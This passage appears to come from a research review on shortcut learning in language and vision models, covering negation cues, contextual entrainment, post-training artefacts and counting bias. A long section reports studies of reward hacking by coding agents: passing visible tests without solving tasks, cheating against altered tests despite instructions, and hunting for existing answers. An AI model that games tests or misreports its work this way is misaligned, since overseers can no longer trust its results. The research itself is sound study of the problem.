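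GPT-4 did worse with a different cue. The experimenters added true but irrelevant phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell 31.3 points, from 85.6% to 54.3%, while the largest LLaMA2 model's fell 5.3 points, from 57.7% to 52.4%.

### Words that merely appear in the context

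*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler effect of the prompt called contextual entrainment. A language model becomes more likely to produce a word once the word has appeared in the prompt, even if it is unrelated to the question. This tendency usually helps with prediction, because words often recur in ordinary writing, but it becomes a shortcut when the word is irrelevant or false.

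The experimenters put a short text before a factual question and measured

boost = score of a word with the text − score of the word without it.

The score here is the logit, the number that a model converts into a probability. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted the curve

boost = a × Nᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means that the boost shrinks as models grow. The table shows the boost for a wrong answer to "The capital of Germany is".

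| Text before the question | Wrong answer | Boost at 111 million | Boost at 13 billion | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| "The water is warm." | warm | – | – | +0.09 |
| "Calculator." | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

The sentences are examples, and the figures are averages over questions about 47 kinds of fact. A tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the boost from a false statement but raises the boost from a random word by about 65%. The largest model is about four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but more than twice as susceptible to random words.

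Larger Cerebras-GPT models were also trained on more text, so the comparison mixes the effects of model size and amount of training text. The Pythia models show the same pattern even though they were all trained on the same amount of text, so the pattern does not require more training text. The larger Pythia models did use more compute, however.

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that as models grow, they get better both at reproducing patterns in their context and at suppressing content that conflicts with what they have learned. A false statement about Germany triggers both tendencies, but a random word triggers only the first because it makes no claim that could conflict with what the model has learned. This is an interpretation of the models' outputs, as the team did not look for separate mechanisms inside the networks.

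The experiment shows that greater size can weaken one response to misleading context and strengthen another in the same model. Even in the largest model, though, a false statement had a slightly stronger effect than a random word. A higher score for "Calculator" also doesn't mean the model will answer "Calculator", because larger models gave the right answer a higher score to start with.

### Accidental patterns in post-training data

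Post-training is the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers assemble its data from many collections, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that models also learn accidental differences between these collections.

They traced several examples in Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers have published all of its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single collection of coding problems. The model sometimes answers formally worded requests with code, even when they have nothing to do with programming. Another collection includes about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and trains the model to reject them. The model also rejected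 a true premise when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, replying that Franklin did not invent it.

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues compared them on three accidental patterns:

- **Language:** the models give unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian.
- **Wording:** the models leave out any introduction to their code when a request contains the phrase "Write a Python function".
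- **Backstory:** the models switch to a particular format for mathematical solutions when a problem includes a character's backstory.

For each pattern, the experimenters added the triggering feature to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour occurred. All three versions had clearly learned the patterns, the smallest most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. A fiftyfold increase in parameters did not come close to removing the patterns, though three patterns are too few to rule out a modest benefit from scale.

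Changing the data had a clearer effect. The team trained models with different numbers of invention questions and found that they rejected true facts less often when it either removed some of the false-premise questions or added questions with true premises and ordinary answers. The added questions are counterexamples to the rule "reject any question in this form". Without them, a larger model has no more evidence than a smaller one that the form of the question is irrelevant.

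The team also searched for misplaced behaviours in leading models from late 2025. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. An automated search for unjustified contradictions succeeded in 52% of its final attempts with Haiku 4.5, 39% with the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 9% with Opus 4.5, the most capable. For unnecessary code, the rates were 28%, 15% and 32% respectively, so greater capability did not reduce every kind of error. The search selected prompts that caused errors, so these rates don't measure how often the errors occur in normal use.

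### Prior knowledge as a shortcut

General knowledge can act as a shortcut. A model that recognises a dog in a photograph can answer that the dog has four legs without counting them, and will almost always be right. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals. They asked five leading vision-language models to count the legs.

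The models made no mistakes on a set of unaltered images. On the altered animals, their average accuracy was 2.1%, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

In a small vision-language model, the image network picked up an animal's extra leg, but the language model's answers did not reflect it. A simple classifier trained on the image network's output told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy, while the complete model scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing.

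Vo and colleagues compared open models of different sizes on seven kinds of image, including altered logos, flags, chessboards and animals. The bias rate is the share of answers that match the usual count or another familiar response.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12 billion | 12.2 | 59.0 |
| Pixtral-Large | 124 billion | 13.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 16.6 | 52.6 |
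| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | 13.9 | 67.9 |

In both families, the larger model gave the familiar answer more often. Accuracy changed little, so most of the extra familiar answers seem to have replaced other mistakes. On the animals alone, all four models scored between 0% and 0.2%, so their accuracy barely differed.

Training on counting mattered far more than size. Moondream-2B, a small model with this training, got 74.4% of the altered animals right. The Molmo models, which also had it, scored 45.8% with 7 billion parameters and 48.9% with 72 billion. GPT-5, a much more capable model overall, scored 4.8%.

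In *CounterCount*, a follow-up study with newer models, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with size. They made 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models, mostly open ones with up to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual count.

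In most of the open families, larger models were more accurate on the altered images and gave the usual count less often, but Gemma-3 got worse with size. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse on the altered images than the best open models. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on the ordinary images (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, compared with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B.

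The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Alzahrani and colleagues used newer models, gave them four answers to choose from and kept most counts small. Some of the 2025 images have many things to count, such as the lines on a Go board, and a model might fall back on the familiar answer because counting them is hard. No experiment has tested the same model families on both sets, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

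In CounterCount, models gave the usual count for about two-thirds of images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of images with parts added. The same model would therefore look much more dependent on prior knowledge in a test made up mostly of missing parts than in one made up mostly of added parts.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of visual shortcuts in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They started with questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept the errors they could attribute to a misleading association. This gave them 124 patterns, which they used to test 15 vision-language models. The best model answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly, partly because the team chose the questions from GPT-4o's errors, which similar models are likely to share. Fine-tuning on generated examples of some of the patterns raised accuracy to 78.4% on patterns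 that were not in the fine-tuning data, so varied counterexamples helped with new shortcuts as well as familiar ones.

### Longer reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This increases the computation they use for each question, but not their number of parameters or their training data. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looks for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one of them, a model predicts students' grades from facts such as their hours of study and sleep and their level of stress.

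Study time is the best predictor of grades in this data, and the one most people would guess. With little reasoning, models relied mainly on it. As they reasoned longer, some gave more weight to features such as sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict grades less well, and their predictions got worse. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

Reasoning usually helped a little in the altered-image tests. Alzahrani and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode in four models raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points. On some of their questions, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. The share of familiar answers kept falling, so the later drop in accuracy came from other mistakes rather than a return to the shortcut. Models may also reason longest about the questions that are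 hardest for them, which would lower accuracy at those lengths even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

Solved examples helped with predicting students' grades but greatly increased the largest LLaMA2 model's reliance on word overlap. The grade examples probably helped because they included students' actual grades, which are evidence that sleep and stress matter less than they seem to. The word-overlap examples were three random pairs from MNLI, which were unlikely to include a counterexample to the overlap heuristic because MNLI has so few.

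Even showing a model counterexamples doesn't always overcome a shortcut. Vo and colleagues showed two models a labelled picture of a normal animal and one of an animal with an extra leg before asking about a new picture. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, and to 60.8% when the prompt also said that the labels had been checked and that the new animal had an unusual number of legs. The same changes raised the accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, from 0.2% to 1.8% and then to 8.3%. Some of o4-mini's responses disputed the labels.

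### What these conditions share

In most of these cases, few or none of the available examples contradict the shortcut. The four examples in a prompt all agree with the planted word, Tülu 3's data contains too few ordinary answers to questions about inventions, and nearly every photographed dog has four legs. A larger model may be better at learning from its examples, but this doesn't help if the examples support the shortcut. The CelebA training data did include counterexamples, but the large networks could memorise them.

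This account doesn't explain why greater size reduced reliance on prior knowledge in most CounterCount families but not in Gemma-3, or why o4-mini made so little use of the counterexamples in its prompt.

The best evidence that the effect of model size depends on the share of counterexamples comes from simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, which varied the two separately. Each of the 3,000 artificial training examples had an intended feature and a more informative shortcut feature. When only 10% of the examples contradicted the shortcut, a small model had the lowest error on the worst-performing group, at 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When half of the examples contradicted it, large models had lower worst-group error than every small model.

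## Do more capable coding agents take fewer shortcuts?

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and write programs over many steps. Developers usually score its work with automated tests, both during training and when checking its output. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but fails on any other input.

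A coding agent's shortcut works in much the same way as a classifier's. Passing the tests usually goes together with solving the problem, just as cows usually appear on grass, but an agent can pass the tests without solving the problem. Its score is the same in both cases, so the shortcut goes unnoticed until someone checks the program in another way.

The main difference between an agent's shortcut and a classifier's is that the agent may know its solution is not the intended one. An agent has read a description of its task, whereas a classifier that relies on texture was never told to use shape. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models that show their reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often describing the hack as a sensible way to save effort. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities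 to cheat in text-based games, and some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them. Intent is still hard to establish in any one case, since an agent may open a file while exploring or run into a bug by accident. The odd habits that Tülu 3 picked up in post-training are closer to a classifier's shortcut, because nothing indicates that the model recognised them as mistakes.

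### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, combines the same features as a real user would. The measure is

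gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, still had gaps of 43 to 48 points. Gaps also tended to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks needing more than 25,000.

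A smaller gap doesn't mean a model is less likely to cheat. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues don't consider that a deliberate exploit. Stronger models may have smaller gaps simply because they write better programs. Similarly, larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds partly because they made fewer mistakes of every kind.

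Adding visible tests that combine features is similar to adding counterexamples to a training set. This reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on a compiler task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help an agent that already has the necessary skill, but can widen the gap when the features are hard to combine.

A coding agent can write an honest solution and still end up with a hack if a separate program picks the final version by its score. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the agent compared only the visible scores, so it chose a different version that passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones.

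### A downward trend at one developer

*EvilGenie*, first released in November 2025, comes closer to measuring deliberate hacking. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in an environment where cheating was easy. They used automated checks and AI judges to flag suspicious solutions, then reviewed those by hand.

On the 145 problems with fair tests, OpenAI's Codex hacked once, Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI once. On the other nine, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors, they hacked four, three and two times respectively. Nine problems are too few to compare the agents, but the higher rate suggests that agents hack more when honest work is unlikely to pass.

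Gabor and colleagues then compared ten models in a common setup, including some from 2026. They found no significant overall trend in hacking rate by release date, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose. They caution that the same problems are easier for newer models, which may still hack on harder ones.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. Of the eight models tested, the more capable ones generally cheated more. GPT-5, which performed best on the original tasks, cheated on 54% of one set of altered tasks, although the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. But Anthropic's newer models again cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

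The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. On another set of problems, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Cheating rates also include some less serious behaviour. Gabor and colleagues point out that a user may want the model to correct a faulty test.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This can make the model more capable, but it can also teach it to hack. Thaman's benchmark tests 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing log files and speeding up programs, and every task can be solved honestly. The table shows results for seven of the models. The hard versions of the tasks take more work to solve honestly but offer the same opportunities to hack.

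| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Hacking, standard tasks (%) | Hacking, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture, pretraining and number of parameters (671 billion). V3's post-training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero hacked far more often in all four kinds of task, and neither size nor pretraining data can explain the difference. Thaman cautions that the entire post-training process differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

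Capability and hacking have no consistent relationship in these results. OpenAI's o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o and hacked about 13 times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not hack on the standard tasks. Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful, but their hacking rates were 0% and 11.8%, respectively.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of hacking rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in others, possibly because much of the training involved code. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings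 to hack.

A very capable model can also cheat unusually often. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard agent setup. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR warns that prompts and task wording can affect cheating rates.

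### Harder tasks and the cost of honest work

A hack is more attractive when it saves more effort:

saving = effort of the honest solution − effort of the hack.

In one of Thaman's tasks, an honest solution takes about eight tool calls (commands or file operations), while a hack by o3 took two. If the honest solution took 16 calls and the hack still took two, the hack would avoid 14 calls instead of about six. An agent that prefers less work should therefore hack more often as the honest solution gets harder, if the hack stays equally easy.

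Thaman's results fit this prediction. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, and all 13 models hacked at a higher rate on the hard tasks. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be individually statistically significant, but they fit EvilGenie's warning that a model that doesn't hack on one set of problems may still hack on harder ones.

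When Thaman made the test environment harder to hack, the average hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

Roth and colleagues varied difficulty more systematically. They tested five models on three single-player games, each with five levels of difficulty. In one game, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest honest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. In most combinations of model and game, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty.

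In a separate experiment, the game stayed the same but the planted hack was made harder to find, and the models hacked less often. Two of the five models hacked every time when the hack was easiest to find and never when it was harder to find.

These experiments don't show that the agents hack to save computation, because a harder task also lowers the chance of honest success. Roth and colleagues made the word game Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. This makes winning less likely without making the game longer, so an agent that hacks may be avoiding a loss instead of saving effort. Thaman's hard tasks also had tighter limits on time and memory.

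Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested hacked more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, although the difference was within the margin of error for three. If agents hacked only to avoid thinking, letting them think more should not make them hack more. However, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects hacking by measuring how early in its reasoning a model can obtain the reward, and models that hack need only a small part of their reasoning to do so. Both results could hold if a hack takes thought to find but little computation to carry out.

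### Recent models and training against hacking

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested eight coding models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families. Each model made three attempts at 20 tasks from large open-source projects, chosen to be difficult and absent from public benchmarks. Gui removed the solutions from the environment and cut off the internet, then counted how often the models tried to find an existing answer. Nearly every model tried, mostly on the harder tasks.

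Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answer was available. That would explain why they kept looking for answers that weren't there, but Gui could not examine their training to check. Some of the actions counted as attempts are also common in ordinary programming.

The study does not rank the models, and its results within model families are mixed. On the tasks from two of the three projects, excluding one task where searching the system was part of the job, Kimi K2.7 made no attempts, while the newer Kimi K3 made attempts on three tasks. GLM-5.3 made attempts on three tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash on five.

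Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested as a baseline, did almost nothing suspicious, and its only flagged actions were searches on the task where searching was reasonable. This fits the downward trend among Anthropic's models, but the trend may not continue. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a coding benchmark, found signs that Claude Fable 5 recognised it was being benchmarked in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI reports that this awareness tends to accompany a search for existing solutions, but the percentages don't measure how often either model hacked.

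Developers have also trained later models against hacking, so a newer Claude model may hack less because it is more capable, because Anthropic trained it differently, or both. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list methods that developers and researchers have used to reduce hacking, including repairing training tasks after models exploit them, giving AI judges more detailed scoring rules and changing training prompts.

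None of these studies isolates the effect of model size as closely as the BERT experiments did. The closest comparison is from the games, where GPT-5.4 had an average hacking rate of 8.5% and GPT-5.4 mini 10.0%, but the two may have been trained differently. Across the 12 models tested in the games, skill predicted hacking poorly. For example, Gemma-4-31B won 39.6% of the games in which it didn't hack and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3%, but their hacking rates were almost the same, at 9.0% and 9.5%.

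## Why would size and varied data weaken a shortcut?

Larger models, and models trained on more varied data, often rely less on shortcuts, but better scores on a test such as HANS don't show why. Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms. A larger model may learn more from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. It may also forget less of what it learned from them as training continues. Varied data may include more of these examples, and may help a model learn useful features before it trains on the task.

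### Learning from counterexamples

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 99.9% of 390,000 training pairs and fails on the other 390. A rule that gets every pair right would raise average accuracy by only 0.1 points, or ten pairs in a test set of 10,000. The two rules agree on the other 389,610 training pairs, so SGD on those pairs doesn't favour the better rule. With 32 pairs in each training batch, only about one batch in 32 contains a counterexample.

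These few pairs can still have a large effect late in training. The standard loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A model that follows the shortcut with 99.9% confidence has a loss of about 0.001 on each pair where the shortcut works and about 6.9 on each counterexample. The 390 counterexamples then make up 87% of the total loss. With further training, the model can reduce this loss by learning a better rule or by memorising the 390 exceptions.

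MNLI resembles this example. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found 727 counterexamples to the word-overlap rule among MNLI's 393,000 pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because the two teams used different criteria. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on all of HANS. They also fine-tuned models on the Quora question pairs and tested them on PAWS. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

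| Model | HANS (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Researchers tested whether the gains on HANS came from the counterexamples by removing more and more of MNLI's non-entailed pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply for every model. Once enough of these pairs were gone, most pretrained models did no better than chance, although RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. Pretraining and size had therefore helped the models learn from counterexamples, but the models still needed counterexamples in the training data.

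The models also did best where they had the most counterexamples. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, compared with 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

Counterexamples took longer to learn than other pairs. BERT-base's accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs stopped improving after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on held-out counterexamples kept improving until about the tenth. This helps explain why longer fine-tuning lowered HEUR scores even when ordinary accuracy barely changed.

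Some counterexamples are also harder to learn from than others. The Quora data contains 247 pairs like those in PAWS, but pretrained models did little or no better on PAWS than the model without pretraining. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. HANS uses a handful of short templates, while PAWS sentences are longer and more complex. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough for one pattern but far too few for another, which could be why size barely reduced reliance on overlap in the paraphrase experiments.

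Bandel and colleagues looked for signs that, even before fine-tuning, larger models are better at learning from rare material. They took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and used three GPT-2 models to rank them by probability. They then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted hidden words in the most and least probable fifths of the sentences, using perplexity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and higher for worse ones.

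| Increase in parameters | Perplexity, probable sentences | Perplexity, improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 4 to 11 million | 13.9 to 5.6 (60% better) | 75.6 to 31.7 (58% better) |
| BERT, 11 to 41 million | 5.6 to 3.2 (43%) | 31.7 to 16.0 (50%) |
| BERT, 41 to 110 million | 3.2 to 2.5 (22%) | 16.0 to 11.2 (30%) |
| BERT, 110 to 355 million | 2.5 to 2.4 (4%) | 11.2 to 9.5 (15%) |
| RoBERTa, 110 to 355 million | 2.4 to 2.2 (8%) | 14.1 to 9.4 (33%) |

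From base to large, the models improved by 15–33% on improbable sentences but only 4–8% on probable ones. The smallest BERT models improved about equally on both. Perhaps small models are still learning common material, while larger ones have nearly finished learning it and improve mostly on less common material. The probable sentences also left less room for improvement, since perplexity can't fall below 1. Bandel and colleagues describe the link to counterexamples as speculation, and an improbable sentence need not contradict any shortcut.

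The main weakness of this explanation is that a model can fit counterexamples without learning from them. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), image models often classified every counterexample in their training data correctly but did poorly on new ones, as ResNet-50 had on Waterbirds.

### Forgetting less between rare examples

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain the advantage of size by competition between common and rare tasks. They began with a small network that learns up to 32 artificial prediction tasks through one shared layer. They proved that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, where

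utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces error on that task.

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and a rare task 1%. For both tasks, the best feature reduces error on that task by 1 unit, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/9, and so on. The rare task's best feature then reduces average error across all the data by 0.01. The common task's ninth feature reduces it by 0.99/81, or 0.012, and its tenth by 0.99/100, or 0.0099. A network with room for nine features will use all of them for the common task, however much data it is trained on. A network with room for ten will also learn the rare task's best feature.

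A larger network also retains more of what it learns from rare examples. Each rare example changes the network's parameters slightly. A small network still makes many errors on the common tasks, so those tasks keep producing large updates that erase the change before the next rare example. A larger network has almost finished learning the common tasks, so they produce only small updates, and the next rare example can add to the earlier change.

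To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for long stretches, such as 1,280 training steps, then supplied the missing examples in a single batch, so the total number of rare examples stayed the same. Small networks learned a little from each of these batches and lost nearly all of it before the next. Larger networks kept more and improved over time.

The team then pretrained OLMo language models on up to 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text with artificial tasks mixed in. The models came in five sizes, with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each of 100 random words stood for a secret number from 0 to 99. One task was to compare the numbers behind two words, and the other was to add them and give the word for the last two digits of the sum.

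The tasks' frequency ranged from once every ten batches to 1,000 times per batch. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones and also answered correctly for new pairs of words. Addition was harder. Only the larger models learned to add new pairs, and they did so when the task was fairly common. Models also learned less from 100 examples every 100 batches than from one example in every batch.

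Huang and colleagues also measured how similar the updates from ordinary text were to the direction that would improve the comparison task, using only the neurons most involved in that task. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, where 0 means unrelated, and varied widely from batch to batch. It was almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what that model had learned about the task.

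They caution that this only partly explains why larger models learn more. Larger models can also represent more complex functions and may need fewer examples. The experiments included no models above 4 billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues discuss rare tasks, so applying their result to counterexamples to a shortcut is an inference. This means treating the pairs that support the shortcut as a common task and the counterexamples as a rare one. The analogy is imperfect because their small network has a separate output layer for each task, and the experimenters specify which one to use. A counterexample in MNLI has no such label and looks much like the pairs that support the shortcut, so the model must also learn to tell them apart.

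An older experiment on forgetting supports the analogy. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) recorded which MNLI pairs a model never classified correctly or got right and later got wrong. A simple model that ignores word order had 63,390 such pairs, a small recurrent network had 46,740, and BERT-base had 17,748. Counterexamples were unusually common among these pairs. Entailed pairs share more words than other pairs in MNLI as a whole, but entailed pairs share fewer words than the others among those the simple model never learned or later forgot.

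Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT a second time, using only the simple model's 63,390 pairs. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, compared with 63.6% after extra training on the same number of random pairs. The simple model's pairs were therefore useful, but the results don't isolate the effect of size, because the three models also differ in design and only BERT was a pretrained language model.

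*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) studies counterexamples and model capacity together. Models had to decide whether the sum of a list of whole numbers was odd or even, and the shortcut was to check only the largest number. Raising the share of training examples that agreed with the shortcut from 50% to 90% made models more likely to learn the correct rule, but only if they had enough capacity. The proposed explanation is that a model soon learns the 90% that agree with the shortcut, which then produce only small updates, while the 10% that are counterexamples keep producing large ones. This resembles the competition that Huang and colleagues describe, but the arithmetic task is very different from MNLI, where counterexamples make up only about 0.2% of the data.

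But remembering examples better doesn't guarantee that a model learns a better rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that remembering individual examples is a step towards learning the general pattern behind them. In the CelebA experiments, large networks seem to have remembered examples without learning that pattern.

### Mixing sources

More varied training data can weaken a shortcut even if the model stays the same. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and the shortcut is to label any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. One source has 1,000 travel photographs, half of cows and half of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Another has 1,000 zoo photographs, also split evenly between cows and camels, in which each animal appears equally often on grass and on sand.

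| Training set | Images | Counterexamples | Shortcut is right (%) | Correlation between cue and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 1,000 | 50 | 95 | 0.90 |
| Travel, twice as many | 2,000 | 100 | 95 | 0.90 |
| Zoo | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Travel and zoo | 2,000 | 550 | 72.5 | 0.45 |

Doubling the travel photographs doubles the number of counterexamples but leaves the shortcut as accurate as before. Adding the zoo photographs instead halves the correlation, and a network that follows the shortcut now misclassifies 27.5% of its training images. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes from the source of its images, not their number.

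Adding a second source helps only if the cue's correlation with the label differs between the sources. If the second source also showed 95% of its cows on grass, adding it would not change the correlation. Mixing sources can even create a new shortcut. If most of the zoo animals were cows, for example, a network could learn that a fence means "cow". Tülu 3 learned accidental patterns of this kind from differences between its training collections. Web data can also contain some classes far more often than others. Wen and colleagues found that this imbalance made CLIP models more biased towards common classes, although variety within each class reduced the bias.

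### Learning the intended feature in advance

Varied pretraining data can also help by making the intended feature easy to use before the model is trained on the task. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which networks given two equally predictive features usually relied on the one that was easier to read from the network's output before training. A network that can already recognise animals might therefore rely less on a cue such as background.

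Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, compared a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with an untrained copy. The task was to tell dogs from cats, but 95% of the cats in the training set were dark and 95% of the dogs light. The team measured availability, an estimate of how easily a network can learn a set of labels from its current state, for both the true labels and the labels that the shortcut would give.

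The shortcut was more available to the untrained network, which came to rely on it. In the pretrained network, the true labelling was more available throughout training, and the answers depended more on the animal. The networks had the same size and task data, so the difference came from pretraining.

ImageNet already contains labelled dogs and cats, so pretraining had taught the network in this experiment almost exactly the distinction it needed. The experiment therefore does not show that varied pretraining helps with unfamiliar tasks. Even relevant pretraining isn't always enough to prevent reliance on a shortcut. ImageNet also contains many kinds of bird, yet a pretrained ResNet-18 recognised 93% of waterbirds over water and only 47% over land. On CelebA, the same kind of network labelled 83% of blonde women as blonde but only 40% of blonde men.

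A model can also represent a feature without using it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned them on tasks they could solve using either a grammatical feature or a surface feature. The models needed far more text to prefer the grammatical features than to represent them. A model pretrained on a small dataset may therefore learn the intended feature but still rely on the shortcut.

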